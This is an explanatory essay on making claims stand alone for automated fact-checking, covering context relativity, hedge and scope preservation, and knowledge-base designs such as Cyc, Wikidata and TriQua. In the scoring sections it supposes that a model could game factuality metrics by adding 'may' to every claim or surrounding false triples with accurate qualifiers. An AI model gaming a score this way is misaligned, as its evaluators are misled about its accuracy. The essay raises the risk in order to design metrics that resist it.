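So far, context has meant the circumstances in which someone makes a claim. John MacFarlane argues that the truth of some claims also depends on the circumstances in which someone judges them. If he is right, a stored verdict on such a claim may not hold for a reader whose standards differ from those of the person who gave it.

Suppose John disliked green tea in 1982, when he was ten, but loves it in 2019. On MacFarlane's view, the young John was right to say "Green tea is not tasty", because it was true by his taste then. But in 2019 he must take it back, because it is false by his taste now. If "tasty" meant "tasty to me at the moment", his 1982 statement would still be true and he would have nothing to take back. The theory depends on this rule about taking statements back, because without it speakers would follow exactly the same rules as on the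 ordinary theory of truth, and "true for the person judging" would add nothing.

If MacFarlane is right, the usual repair of naming the judge removes the disagreement that made someone want a verdict. "Green tea is tasty to John in 2019" is easy to check, but George, who hates green tea, can accept it.

Taste rarely matters to fact-checkers, but MacFarlane also applies his theory to knowledge, statements about the future and words like "might". "The missing hikers might be in the north valley" can seem true at noon and false at three, after a search team has covered the whole valley without finding them. Storing a verdict of "true" without its time and supporting evidence would be dangerous.

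Other disputes about relativity make no difference in practice. Recanati and colleagues discuss "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is true now but wasn't when Kyoto was the capital. On one theory, the sentence always expresses the same proposition, which changes from false to true. On another, the present tense makes it express a different proposition at each time. Adding a date lets the claim stand alone on either theory.

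### What verification needs

An eternal sentence must have the same truth conditions in every possible context. Fact-checkers can get by with less. They need a claim to receive the same verdict in every context where their system will read it, and that verdict must match what the original sentence deserved. Let *s* be the original sentence and *o* its context, let *c* be the finished claim, and let *R* be all the contexts in which the system will read it. Then:

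verdict on c in r = verdict on s in o, for every r in R

"Verdict" here means the conclusion a careful reader with all the relevant evidence would reach, so a failed search doesn't make a claim unstable. The comparison with the original context matters because a claim can be stable and still wrong. "France has a population of 66.8 million" is false wherever anyone reads it, although the sentence it came from was true.

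Developers partly decide what *R* contains. A tool that checks a chatbot's answer on the spot has to cover only one user, one date and one question, while a permanent database has to work for unknown readers. Neither has to rule out far-fetched interpretations, such as reading an order for steak as allowing the steak to arrive encased in concrete.

It's also enough for the verdicts to match, even where the meanings differ. If Pia's tree had ordinary green leaves, "The leaves are green" would be true for her purposes and for the botanist's. Szabó made a stronger claim, that "The ring is gold" would be true on any use if the ring were chemically pure gold. Longworth offers a counterexample in which George is collecting *impure* gold jewellery to melt down, and Kim tells him "The ring is gold" about a pure gold ring. Longworth thinks George and Kim could come to agree that this was false. It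 seems more natural to call it true but unhelpful. If so, a pure gold ring counts as gold on any use, even though people disagree about alloys.

Whether a claim is stable therefore depends on the facts as well as the wording, and a system may not be able to tell before it has seen the evidence. One solution is to list the readings that likely users would have in mind and judge each of them. If the verdicts match, the system can report a single verdict. Otherwise, it can report the verdict for each reading. Philosophers who study vagueness have a similar idea called *supervaluation*, which counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Judging every reading differs from Claimify's rule of refusing any sentence that readers would interpret in different ways. It also keeps the system from using the evidence to pick a convenient interpretation, because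 no reading is dropped for failing.

The method can't cover a reading that nobody thought to list, which is Waismann's point again. Stable verdicts on each claim also don't guarantee that a database can safely draw conclusions from several claims together. Suppose "The river is polluted" is true by the standard for drinking water, and "The council closes polluted rivers to swimmers" is true by the standard for bathing. A program that combined the two could wrongly conclude that the council has closed the river to swimmers. Quine wanted sentences with fixed truth values partly to make such inferences safe.

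### A birth date, a river and a drug

Even a claim as plain as "George Washington was born on 22 February 1732" depends on an unstated calendar. Britain and its colonies then used the Julian calendar and began the new year on 25 March, so people at the time gave the date as 11 February 1731. A verifier that found only a record from the time could reject the correct claim. Adding "in the Gregorian calendar" solves this, though most claims about people born in the past century don't need it. Someone could still ask at what exact moment a birth takes place, but the answer would hardly ever change the date. For birth dates, shared names cause far more trouble than the kind of context dependence Travis and Searle describe.

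"The river is polluted" is harder to make stand alone. A rewriter can usually add the river's name, the stretch and the date, as Stanley's checklist would suggest, but "polluted", like "green", can still be true for one purpose and false for another. Under European Union rules, inland bathing water can contain up to 500 *E. coli* bacteria per 100 millilitres and still rate as excellent, while drinking water must contain none. If a river has 300, a swimmer and someone filling a water bottle could reasonably disagree about whether it is polluted. They would agree about a river full of mercury and raw sewage, so occasion sensitivity matters mainly for rivers that are neither clean nor heavily polluted.

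A rewriter can fix the in-between cases by naming the standard, as in "The river fails the standard for drinking water", if the source makes clear which standard applies. Replacing "polluted" with a measurement also makes the claim more stable, though readers then have to know what 300 bacteria mean. The measurement needs further context too, since a bacterial count can depend on the sample's depth and the laboratory's method. But these details can change whether the river meets the standard only when the count is close to the limit.

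Almost all the arguments apply to "The drug is safe". It leaves out the patient, the dose, the length of treatment and any other medicines, all of which a rewriter could add if the source gives them. The standard of safety also depends on what the drug is for, since a risk that is unacceptable in a remedy for morning sickness can be acceptable in a cancer treatment. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects. Regulators later approved it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy.

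An example of open texture would be an antibiotic that harms none of the people who take it but breeds resistant bacteria that later kill others. The drug would count as safe under a definition that mentions only patients, but the people who wrote that definition might not have wanted it to. The thalidomide disaster wasn't a case of open texture, because everyone agreed that birth defects were a harm once they knew about them.

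A rewriter can add the patients, the dose and the illness to "The drug is safe", and two people with the same trial results can still disagree about whether it is true. One might think that a one-in-10,000 risk of stroke is worth taking to prevent migraines, and the other might not. The verdict depends on how much risk the person judging will accept, whether or not MacFarlane's theory is the right account of this. A system can check how many patients in a trial had strokes, or whether a regulator approved the drug, and those verdicts would not depend on who is judging. But neither claim has the same content as "The drug is safe", so the system should present them as evidence about safety and not as rewrites of the original claim.

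Choi and colleagues' annotators met a different difficulty when they rewrote Wikipedia sentences. They struggled with sentences that relied on a lot of earlier text, even when the meaning was definite, as in the remark about the metals' ratios. "The river is polluted" would have seemed easier to them, because they would only have had to name the river.

The study also assumed a shared background, which excluded much of what concerned Searle and Travis, because people who share a background seldom notice that they are relying on it. The number of sentences that annotators gave up on is therefore a poor measure of how many claims depend on a purpose or a standard. Of the texts that were hard to rewrite, social media posts come closest to Searle's examples. A program trained only on the annotators' edits could resolve every name and pronoun and still treat "The drug is safe" as complete once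 it had filled in the drug's name.

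## Keeping hedges, conditions, scope and attribution

Rewriting a claim usually adds words, while splitting a sentence into claims removes them, which can change the meaning. If "Jones buttered the toast at midnight" is true, it stays true without "at midnight", but removing "may" from "Jones may have buttered the toast" could make a true claim false.

### Why "at midnight" can go

"Jones buttered the toast" follows from "Jones buttered the toast in the kitchen", but it is surprisingly hard to explain why in logic. *Events and Argument Structure* (Wellwood, 2026) describes the problem. If buttering is a relation between Jones and the toast, the longer sentence needs a different relation, between Jones, the toast and the kitchen. Each further detail needs another relation, and logic gives no reason to infer a statement about one relation from a statement about another.

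Davidson's analysis, which Wanner and colleagues applied to the sentence about Hitchcock's death, solves the problem by turning each detail into a separate statement about the same event, joined by "and": it was a buttering of the toast by Jones, it happened in the kitchen, and it happened at midnight. If all of these statements are true, we can delete any of them and the rest will still be true, just as we can drop "red" from "this is a red ball" and the sentence will still be true.

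Splitting a claim can introduce an error when it changes the verb form. Wellwood points out that "Ann was running in the park" entails that she ran in the park, but "Ann was drawing a circle" doesn't entail that she drew a circle, because she may have stopped halfway. A splitter that changes "The company was building a factory in Ohio" to "The company built a factory in Ohio" may therefore report a factory that was never finished. Splitting descriptions can also introduce errors. *CLATTER* (2025), which presents a method for detecting unsupported statements, gives models a "Davidsonian-inspired" example that splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, including "the doors are paint".

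### Words that change what can go

Davidson's reasoning works only if nothing else in the sentence modifies the whole description of the event. The word "may" modifies it by presenting the event as a possibility. Some words also make it unsafe to drop details elsewhere in the sentence.

| Sentence | Can the part in italics go? | Can "at midnight" go? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones *may* have buttered the toast at midnight | No | Yes |
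| *According to Smith*, Jones buttered the toast at midnight | No | Yes |
| Jones did *not* butter the toast at midnight | No | No |
| *If Jones buttered the toast at midnight*, Smith woke up | No | No |
| *Few* guests buttered toast at midnight | No | No |
| *Only* Jones buttered toast at midnight | Yes, but the claim no longer excludes anyone | No |
| Jones made six slices, *excluding those he buttered at midnight* | No | No |

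A splitter can shorten what follows "may" or "according to Smith" if it repeats those words in every claim. After "not", "few" or "only", it has to keep the details, because removing one makes the claim broader. For example, removing "at midnight" from "Jones did not butter the toast at midnight" leaves the claim that Jones did not butter it at any time.

Totals, percentages and superlatives also need their scope stated. Dropping "in France" from "the highest mountain in France", or "over 65" from "40% of patients over 65", changes the claim.

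### The "but perhaps" check

A writer who is unsure whether to cut a phrase can write out the full sentence, then add "but perhaps" followed by a denial of the shortened claim. If the result makes sense, the phrase should stay.

- "Jones buttered the toast at midnight, but perhaps he didn't butter the toast" is a contradiction, so "at midnight" can go.
- "Jones didn't butter the toast at midnight, but perhaps he buttered it at noon" makes sense, so "at midnight" has to stay.
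- "France has 66.8 million people, excluding overseas departments, but perhaps its total population is higher" also makes sense, so the exclusion has to stay.

Dropping "may" from "Jones may have buttered the toast" changes the claim, because the original leaves open the possibility that he didn't. That is why "Jones may have buttered the toast, but perhaps he didn't" sounds fine. Testing the claim without "perhaps" could make "may" seem safe to drop, because "Jones may have buttered the toast, but he didn't" sounds odd.

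A shortened claim should be accurate as readers would naturally understand it. If ten people died in the first hour of a flood, then "Ten people died in the flood" follows logically, but readers will assume that ten is the final toll. More people may have died later, so the claim should keep "in the first hour".

Developers can also give a model a list of things to look for. Magomere and colleagues prompt a model to identify attributions, causes, conditions, time order, comparisons and negations before it splits a sentence, and they require it to keep every quotation with its speaker. Their list omits hedges and words like "only" and "few", so the "but perhaps" check would be a useful addition.

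### Splitting a sentence about a drug trial

Suppose a report contains the sentence "The trial suggests that, in adults over 65, 20 mg of dorvaline a day lowers blood pressure more than amlodipine does." Dorvaline is an invented drug, and amlodipine is a common treatment for high blood pressure. A careless splitter might produce these claims:

| Claim | Does it follow? | Why, or why not |
|---|---|---|
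| Dorvaline lowers blood pressure. | No | The hedge, age group and dose are missing. |
| In adults over 65, 20 mg of dorvaline a day lowers blood pressure. | No | The trial only suggests this. |
| The trial suggests that 20 mg of dorvaline a day lowers blood pressure more than amlodipine does. | No | Perhaps it works less well in younger people. |
| The trial suggests that, in adults over 65, dorvaline lowers blood pressure more than amlodipine does. | No | Perhaps 5 mg works less well than amlodipine. |
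| The trial tested dorvaline on adults over 65. | No | Perhaps the researchers tested younger people and extrapolated. |
| Doctors should prescribe dorvaline to adults over 65. | No | Perhaps it has worse side effects. |
| The trial suggests that, in adults over 65, 20 mg of dorvaline a day lowers blood pressure. | Yes | A drug that lowers it more than another drug does must lower it. |

The only claim that follows leaves out the comparison, which was probably the main finding, so it is better to keep this sentence whole. Even the whole sentence doesn't give the dose of amlodipine, and no splitter can recover a detail that isn't in the source.

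### How often models widen a finding

Language models often drop this kind of detail when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for conclusions that a summary had made broader by:

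- describing a whole category of people or things instead of those in the study
- changing the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion with at least one of these features. When the researchers simply asked for summaries, the number rose to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B.

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added "safe", which was not in the abstract's conclusion.

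Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 4.85 times as many summaries contained one.) Press office writers might do worse than these experts.

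Not all of these changes are mistakes. The study counted changing "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats to "does not significantly increase" them as broadening the claim, though many readers would accept it as ordinary English. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified, so their figures measure how often models broadened a claim, whether or not the broader claim was true.

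Details can also change instead of disappearing. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three families of models rewrite 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. The models tended to drop expressions of place and cause, but they replaced expressions of time and manner with different ones. Replacement is worse for a fact-checker, since a missing date at least prompts someone to look for it.

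### How often hedges disappear

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on single sentences, where there is less reason to leave anything out. The models paraphrased scientific findings and radiology reports, or rewrote them for newspaper readers and patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original.

Models changed the level of certainty in 12.5% to 75% of sentences, depending on the model and the task. Most of the five main models strengthened sentences about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. Larger models also changed certainty when they rewrote findings as news, with Claude Opus 4.7 changing 56% of findings and GPT-5.4 changing 46%. GPT-5.4 was more often too cautious, weakening 31% of findings and strengthening 15%.

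The exact percentages are uncertain because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The study's human annotators had an agreement score of only about 0.25, but the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical annotator did.

Repeated rewriting can make this problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A system that summarises a document, splits the summary and then rewrites each claim can lose a hedge at any of those steps.

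A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but start treatment straight away for "pneumonia". In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tracked 9,184 such phrases as three models summarised clinical notes and rewrote them in plain language. When a model kept the condition, it kept the level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time, and it presented 38% to 45% of conditions as definite. Some of these errors didn't involve hedges, since 35% of the phrases were definite negatives such as "no pneumonia". But when Du and colleagues asked one of the models to classify the certainty of such phrases directly, it was right 78% of the time, so models seem to lose many hedges that they can recognise.

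Hedges are easier to miss in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal hedges became relatively more prominent. A developer who searches only for words like "may" would miss much of this loss.

### What instructions can and can't fix

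Telling a model in general terms to be accurate can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number of ChatGPT-4o summaries with broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's number fell from 31 to 24, but the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled across all the models combined.

More specific instructions work better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* prompts models to write "may be associated with" rather than "causes" where the source is tentative. Du and colleagues told models to preserve hedges rather than turn them into definite claims, which raised the share of correctly preserved phrases by 7 to 19 percentage points. Even in the best case, the models got more than a third of the phrases wrong. Belem and colleagues' instructions, which included one about certainty, reduced the share of changed sentences from 51%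 to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. With these instructions, models strengthened and weakened claims about equally often, so the errors could cancel out in an average even though 40% of the sentences were wrong.

Evidence is mixed on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero and recommend it. Belem and colleagues found that temperature zero changed certainty more often, usually by increasing it. The studies measured different things, so both results could be right, but a developer can't rely on temperature zero to protect both scope and certainty.

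Splitting probably does less damage than summarising, because a splitter doesn't have to shorten the text. Nearly all of Claimify's claims passed Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment test, and a claim that has wrongly lost its hedge would fail it. But the test covered chatbot answers to general questions, and medical notes contain far more hedges that a splitter could lose.

### From "associated with" to "lowers"

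One abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's study reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The study lists this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is more serious. Women with healthier habits may also have had higher incomes or better medical care, and either could explain some of the difference in risk.

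*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls for models handling such findings to acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish a cause, explain why it doesn't, and propose research that could settle the question. A one-sentence claim has no room for all that, but it should at least keep "associated with".

Sometimes the overstatement is already in the source. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier on 81,132 conclusions from studies that observed people without assigning them treatments, and found a causal claim in 31% of them. A splitter that copies such a conclusion will repeat a causal claim that the study may not support.

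The classifier's results group "may reduce" with "is associated with" because general readers often struggle to tell them apart. Fact-checkers should keep them separate, because "may reduce" is an uncertain claim about a cause, while "is associated with" can be a completely certain claim about a correlation.

Relying on abstracts can also lead a model to overstate findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model sometimes judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. The timing is consistent with models removing hedges when they help write papers, but it doesn't prove that they do.

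### When the speaker disappears

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM about up to 300 documents on the campaign to ban TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 answers contained something that the documents didn't support. Only a minority of these errors were invented names or numbers. One answer stated a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact. Others used phrases like "is seen as", which keep some caution but don't identify who holds the view. Because the study had only 40 answers and one annotator, it is better evidence of the kinds of errors that occur than of their frequency.

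*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to a common set of news questions and found serious problems with separating opinion from fact in 6% of them. One answer from Microsoft's Copilot presented a politician's praise for NATO's security guarantees as fact. The EBU and BBC also report that the rate in the BBC's own tests fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% by mid-2025.

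Keeping the attribution can make a disputed statement look confirmed. "According to the White House, the new tariffs match those of other countries" is true if the White House said so, even if the tariffs don't match, but readers could take a verdict of "supported" to mean that they do. The best solution is to check first whether the White House made the statement and, if readers need to know whether the tariffs match, to check that as a second claim. An error in the second claim shouldn't lower the score of a writer who only reported what the White House said.

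### Hedges about evidence and hedges in the content

"The trial suggests that the drug prevents strokes" and "Patients have a 30% risk of a stroke within five years" both sound cautious, but "suggests" describes the strength of the evidence, while "30%" is part of the stated fact. If researchers had all the evidence they could want, they could replace "suggests" with "shows", or discover that the drug doesn't work. But they might still say "30%", with more confidence.

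A sentence can contain both kinds, as in "Early data suggest a 30% risk". The word "may" can express either. "The drug may cause headaches" could mean that nobody knows whether it does, or that it does so only in some patients. If the context makes clear which is meant, a rewriter should write "It is uncertain whether the drug causes headaches" or "The drug causes headaches in some patients".

The hedge in a claim should come from the source or the evidence, because a model's own confidence is a poor replacement for either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

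### How to score a hedged claim

Some people would remove hedges on purpose, because a hedge can make a claim impossible to refute. If "The drug may prevent strokes" only means that prevention is possible, almost no evidence could count against it. A model could then get a perfect factuality score by adding "may" to every claim.

This is a good reason to interpret "may" more strictly, but not to delete it. Deleting it makes the writer responsible for a claim they didn't make. In a research summary, "may" normally means that there is some real evidence for the claim, and that can be false. The verdict should depend on whether the claim's certainty matches the strength of the evidence:

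| Evidence | "The drug may prevent strokes" | "The drug prevents strokes" |
|---|---|---|
| Several large trials agree that it does | Too weak | Supported |
| One small trial found fewer strokes | Supported | Too strong |
| Nobody has studied it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Several large trials found no benefit | Refuted | Refuted |

Belem and colleagues measure the change in certainty between a source and its rewritten version by subtracting one from the other. The same idea works for evidence:

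error = certainty expressed by the claim − certainty justified by the evidence

A positive result means the claim is too strong, and a negative result means it is too weak. Systems should report these errors separately because they can cancel out in an average. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) also treats weakening a claim as an error, and penalises a model for changing "confirmed" to "claims". If claims that are too weak lose some credit, adding "may" everywhere no longer benefits a model.

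For grounding, the system should compare the claim with the cited source to check whether it reports that source correctly. For fact-checking, the system should compare the claim with all the relevant evidence and store the date of that evidence, because a later trial could change the verdict. MacFarlane would add that the verdict can depend on who is judging.

Claims that give a probability need a different method. One patient who has a stroke neither confirms nor refutes a 30% risk, but a large group of patients can test it. A standard approach, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a stroke as 1 and no stroke as 0. A lower average is better. If 30% of patients have strokes, then:

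- stating a 30% risk for each patient gives an average of 0.21
- stating 50% gives 0.25
- stating 0% gives 0.30

A forecaster who always plays safe with 50% therefore does worse than one who gives the right figure.

Some overstatements also matter more than others. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to veterinary questions by having a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much harm each claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A claim rated 5, such as one about a dangerous dose, gets about 50 times the weight of a claim rated 1. This weighting only works if the splitter has kept the dose, because without it the model may rate a dangerous claim as harmless.

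## Storing context beside a claim instead of inside it

A claim about a drug can carry its dose, age group, date and source in its own wording, but it soon becomes long, and one wrong detail makes the whole claim false. The alternative is to keep the claim short and put the rest in separate fields:

- claim: France has a population of 66.8 million
- date: 1 January 2026
- excludes: overseas departments
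- source: Insee

The record as a whole is true, even though the short claim is still false by itself. Storing context this way works only if nobody separates the claim from its fields.

### McCarthy's contexts and how to move between them

John McCarthy wanted a database of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he explains why general statements are hard to write. If someone writes "The book is on the table", a critic can ask what may lie between the book and the table, or how much gravity a spacecraft needs before one thing in it can be "on" another. A sentence that answered every such question would be too long for everyday use.

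McCarthy's solution was to leave the sentence alone and name the context in which it is true. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), he writes this as:

ist(c, p)

It means that the proposition p is true in the context c. For example:

ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")

ist(US legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

A program that stored a sentence about the detective Holmes and one about Justice Holmes without their contexts could conclude that a detective had sat on the Supreme Court. Context also affects which questions have answers. If asked for the maiden name of Holmes's mother, the program could answer "Jackson" for the justice, but the question has no answer for the detective.

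While a program works within one context, it can drop the context label from its sentences. McCarthy calls this entering the context. When the program leaves the context, it puts the label back on its conclusions.

To move a statement to a different context, the program needs a *lifting rule*. One of McCarthy's rules deals with time, and a simplified version looks like this:

ist(c at time t, p) if and only if ist(c, "p at time t")

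Suppose a set of records describes metropolitan France on 1 January 2026 and contains the claim "The population is 66.8 million". When the claim moves to a context with no fixed date, a rule adds the date, giving "The population on 1 January 2026 is 66.8 million". Another rule could add the territory. This is decontextualization, except that the system can wait until someone needs the claim elsewhere and then add only what the new context lacks.

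McCarthy gives a practical example of two databases of jet-engine prices, one General Electric's and the other the US Air Force's. The prices rest on different assumptions about spare parts and warranties, so a program can't tell whether the Air Force's prices are up to date just by comparing numbers. McCarthy proposes a third context in which each price comes with a statement of what it includes, and rules for translating both databases into it. Insee's two population figures likewise need a statement of the territory each covers, because 69.1 million and 66.8 million otherwise seem to conflict.

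### Why Cyc split its knowledge into microtheories

Cyc, a project to write common sense down as logical statements, tried this on a large scale. Lenat (1998), in *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, recalls that fitting every rule into a single world became harder as the database grew. When Cyc passed 100,000 rules in 1989, its developers divided it into hundreds of contexts, or microtheories. The glossary entry *Microtheory*, from Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, defines a microtheory as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions.

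Lenat illustrates the need to store context separately with the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella". He lists more than 20 assumptions behind it, including that the person is about to go outside, has a free hand and isn't in a hurricane, and that umbrellas have been invented. Repeating these assumptions in every rule about rain would be impractical, but a microtheory can state them once. Microtheories also separate claims that contradict each other, such as "Pigs can talk", which is true in *Animal Farm*, and its denial, which is true on a real farm. They make searches faster too, because a program can look in the relevant part of the database first.

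Lenat also shows how a statement should change when it moves. Suppose a microtheory about infantry combat assumes that everyone in it is a male soldier and contains the rule "Almost everyone over 30 has a wife."

| New context | The rule after the move |
|---|---|
| Military, but not assumed to be all male | Almost every man over 30 has a wife |
| Assumed to be all male, but not military | Almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |
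| Neither | Almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife |

Someone writing a standalone claim has to use the last version everywhere, because they don't know where the claim will end up.

Lenat acknowledges that moving statements between microtheories took so much computing that Cyc allowed it only in trivial cases. If one microtheory contained "P implies Q" and another contained P, Cyc might never conclude Q. He also says that choosing the right microtheory for a statement could take a person longer than thinking of the statement, and a wrong choice led to wrong answers later. People who ignored the system ended up with a few enormous microtheories, which defeated the purpose of having separate ones.

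Sharing assumptions also caused trouble, because a rule could inherit assumptions it didn't need. "Wipe your feet on the mat" and "Carry an umbrella" could belong to the same microtheory, but the first rule requires working feet and the second requires working arms. If the microtheory assumes both, Cyc can't apply the umbrella rule to someone who uses a wheelchair. A fact-checking system would make a similar mistake if it copied an article's date onto every claim in it, because "Paris is the capital of France" would then seem to hold only for that day.

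Lenat proposed describing each context by its position on 12 dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic, level of detail and who believes the content. A person entering a statement would mostly choose values from a form instead of searching through thousands of named contexts. This is close to giving each claim its own set of fields.

### What Wikidata and nanopublications record

Wikidata, the free database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, attaches context to individual statements. Each statement links an item to a value through a property, as in France, population, 66.8 million. Editors can then add three things:

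- qualifiers, which give details such as the date or what the figure excludes
- references, which identify the sources
- a rank, which is preferred, normal or deprecated

Ranks let Wikidata hold several values at once. Editors can mark the latest population figure as preferred and keep the older ones as normal. They use "deprecated" for values they consider wrong but want to keep on record, for instance because a well-known source contains the mistake and someone might otherwise add it again.

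Nanopublications, which researchers developed around 2010 mainly for the life sciences, are small data files that each publish a single finding. Each has one part for the assertion, one for its provenance (the study or method it came from) and one for information about the file itself. This separation lets readers distinguish the scientists who made a discovery from the person or program that copied it from their paper.

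The two formats put the same information in different places:

| Information | Wikidata | Nanopublication |
|---|---|---|
| France has 66.8 million people | Property and value | Assertion |
| The figure is for 1 January 2026 | Qualifier | Assertion |
| It excludes the overseas departments | Qualifier | Assertion |
| Insee published it | Reference | Provenance |
| Who created the record, and when | Edit history | Publication information |
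| Users should normally prefer another figure | Rank | A separate nanopublication, if someone writes one |

Wikidata doesn't require a reference for every statement. A reference applies to the whole statement, so a reader can't tell whether the source supports the figure, the exclusion or both. Ranks don't measure how likely a value is to be true. Wikidata's most serious weakness for fact-checking is that its simplest type of query returns the best-ranked value without its qualifiers. A program that looks up a population could therefore receive a number without the year or the exclusion, even though an editor had recorded both.

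A nanopublication's provenance records who made a claim, but the nanopublication can still omit which cases the claim covers. Someone could publish "Dorvaline lowers blood pressure", about the invented drug from the earlier example, with a correct link to the trial but no mention of the dose or the patients' ages. A person could find these details by opening the trial, but a program that reads only the assertion can't tell that anything is missing.

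### The France sentence in TriQua

Liu and colleagues use qualifiers like Wikidata's to check answers from language models. Their system, TriQua, has a model write each fact as a *base triple* and add qualifiers only where the fact needs them. Unlike Wikidata's editors, the model can invent its own labels. With the official figure, the France sentence becomes:

(France, has population of, 66.8 million) + (time: 2026) + (excluding: overseas departments)

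The base triple counts as one unit and so does each qualifier, which makes three here. The score is:

TriQuaScore = supported units ÷ all units

When a fact fails, the verifier also marks the words that are wrong, and only the units containing those words lose credit.

| Version of the sentence | Score as a single claim | TriQuaScore |
|---|---|---|
| 66.8 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments | 1 | 3/3 |
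| The same, but with the year 1926 | 0 | 2/3 |
| The same, but with 64.5 million | 0 | 2/3 |

A score of 2/3 seems fair for a wrong year, and the marked words show an editor what to fix. It seems too high for a wrong population figure. "2026" is neither true nor false by itself, so it's odd to give credit for it when the figure it dates is wrong. A false triple with four correct qualifiers would score 80%, and a model could learn to surround its errors with accurate details. Refusing credit for qualifiers whenever the triple is false would prevent this, but the verifier can't always identify which part is wrong. Metropolitan France had 64.5 million people at some earlier date, so an editor could correct the last version in the table by changing either the number or the year.

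Liu and colleagues ran TriQua with five language models and compared its scores with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The correlation ranged from 0.89 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. However, RefChecker's plain triples, which have no qualifiers, did about as well with four of the five models. With the fifth, their correlation was clearly lower, at 0.86.

TriQua came closer to the human scores than plain triples did, with an average error of about 8 percentage points compared with 8.5 to 10. Its error rose to between 9 and 10 points when Liu and colleagues scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, so partial credit accounts for much of its accuracy. But the human annotators had also scored small facts separately, which favours any system that does the same.

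Biographies also suit plain triples, since much of a person's life fits into statements like "Hitchcock directed *Psycho*". Liu and colleagues ran another test on longer answers about subjects such as psychology and virology. Two models used as judges rated 91% to 93% of RefChecker's triples and 98% to 99% of TriQua's facts as supported by the source text. Qualifiers therefore seem to help more with complicated material, though this test had no human judges.

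When the same qualifier is attached to more than one triple, the program counts it only once in scoring. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for the Brazilian club Corinthians and won two trophies there. TriQua may write one triple for each trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both. Counting both copies of the qualifier would give four units, although the sentence contains three pieces of information.

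TriQua's instructions keep hedges and negations inside the triple, as in "may cause" or "has not been reported". This is sensible, because a program that ignored a qualifier containing "not" would reverse the claim. But the instructions put conditions in qualifiers, and losing a condition can be just as bad. In one of their examples, the definition of a convex function has the base triple "A real-valued function is called convex", which is false without the condition in the qualifier.

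TriQua avoids this danger by always using the triple with its qualifiers. It joins them into one line of text for the search and gives both to the verifier. Storing them in separate fields changes how the system scores a fact and reports errors.

Each added part also gives a claim another way to fail a check. In a test on short claims that came with their evidence, TriQua rejected a claim if any part of it failed. Checking the original claims whole gave a better F1 score, which combines missed and false detections. The difference was slight with one model (86.2 against 85.9) and clear with another (87.6 against 83.5).

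### Knowledge bases that AI could build

Cyc depended on people to choose a context for every statement. Language models can now do this much more cheaply. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes using them for "provenance tracing", which would let anyone who sees a claim look up where it came from. A model would split documents into atomic claims, tag each with its context, and note whether it is new or repeats an earlier source and whether it is a factual matter or an opinion. It would then follow the citations back to the original data.

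Proposals from 2026 describe whole encyclopedias of this kind, in which each claim points to who made it, in what context and on what evidence. The encyclopedias would also store objections and competing views. In some proposals, each reader's own software would judge whom to trust, so people who disagree about a source could still use the same database.

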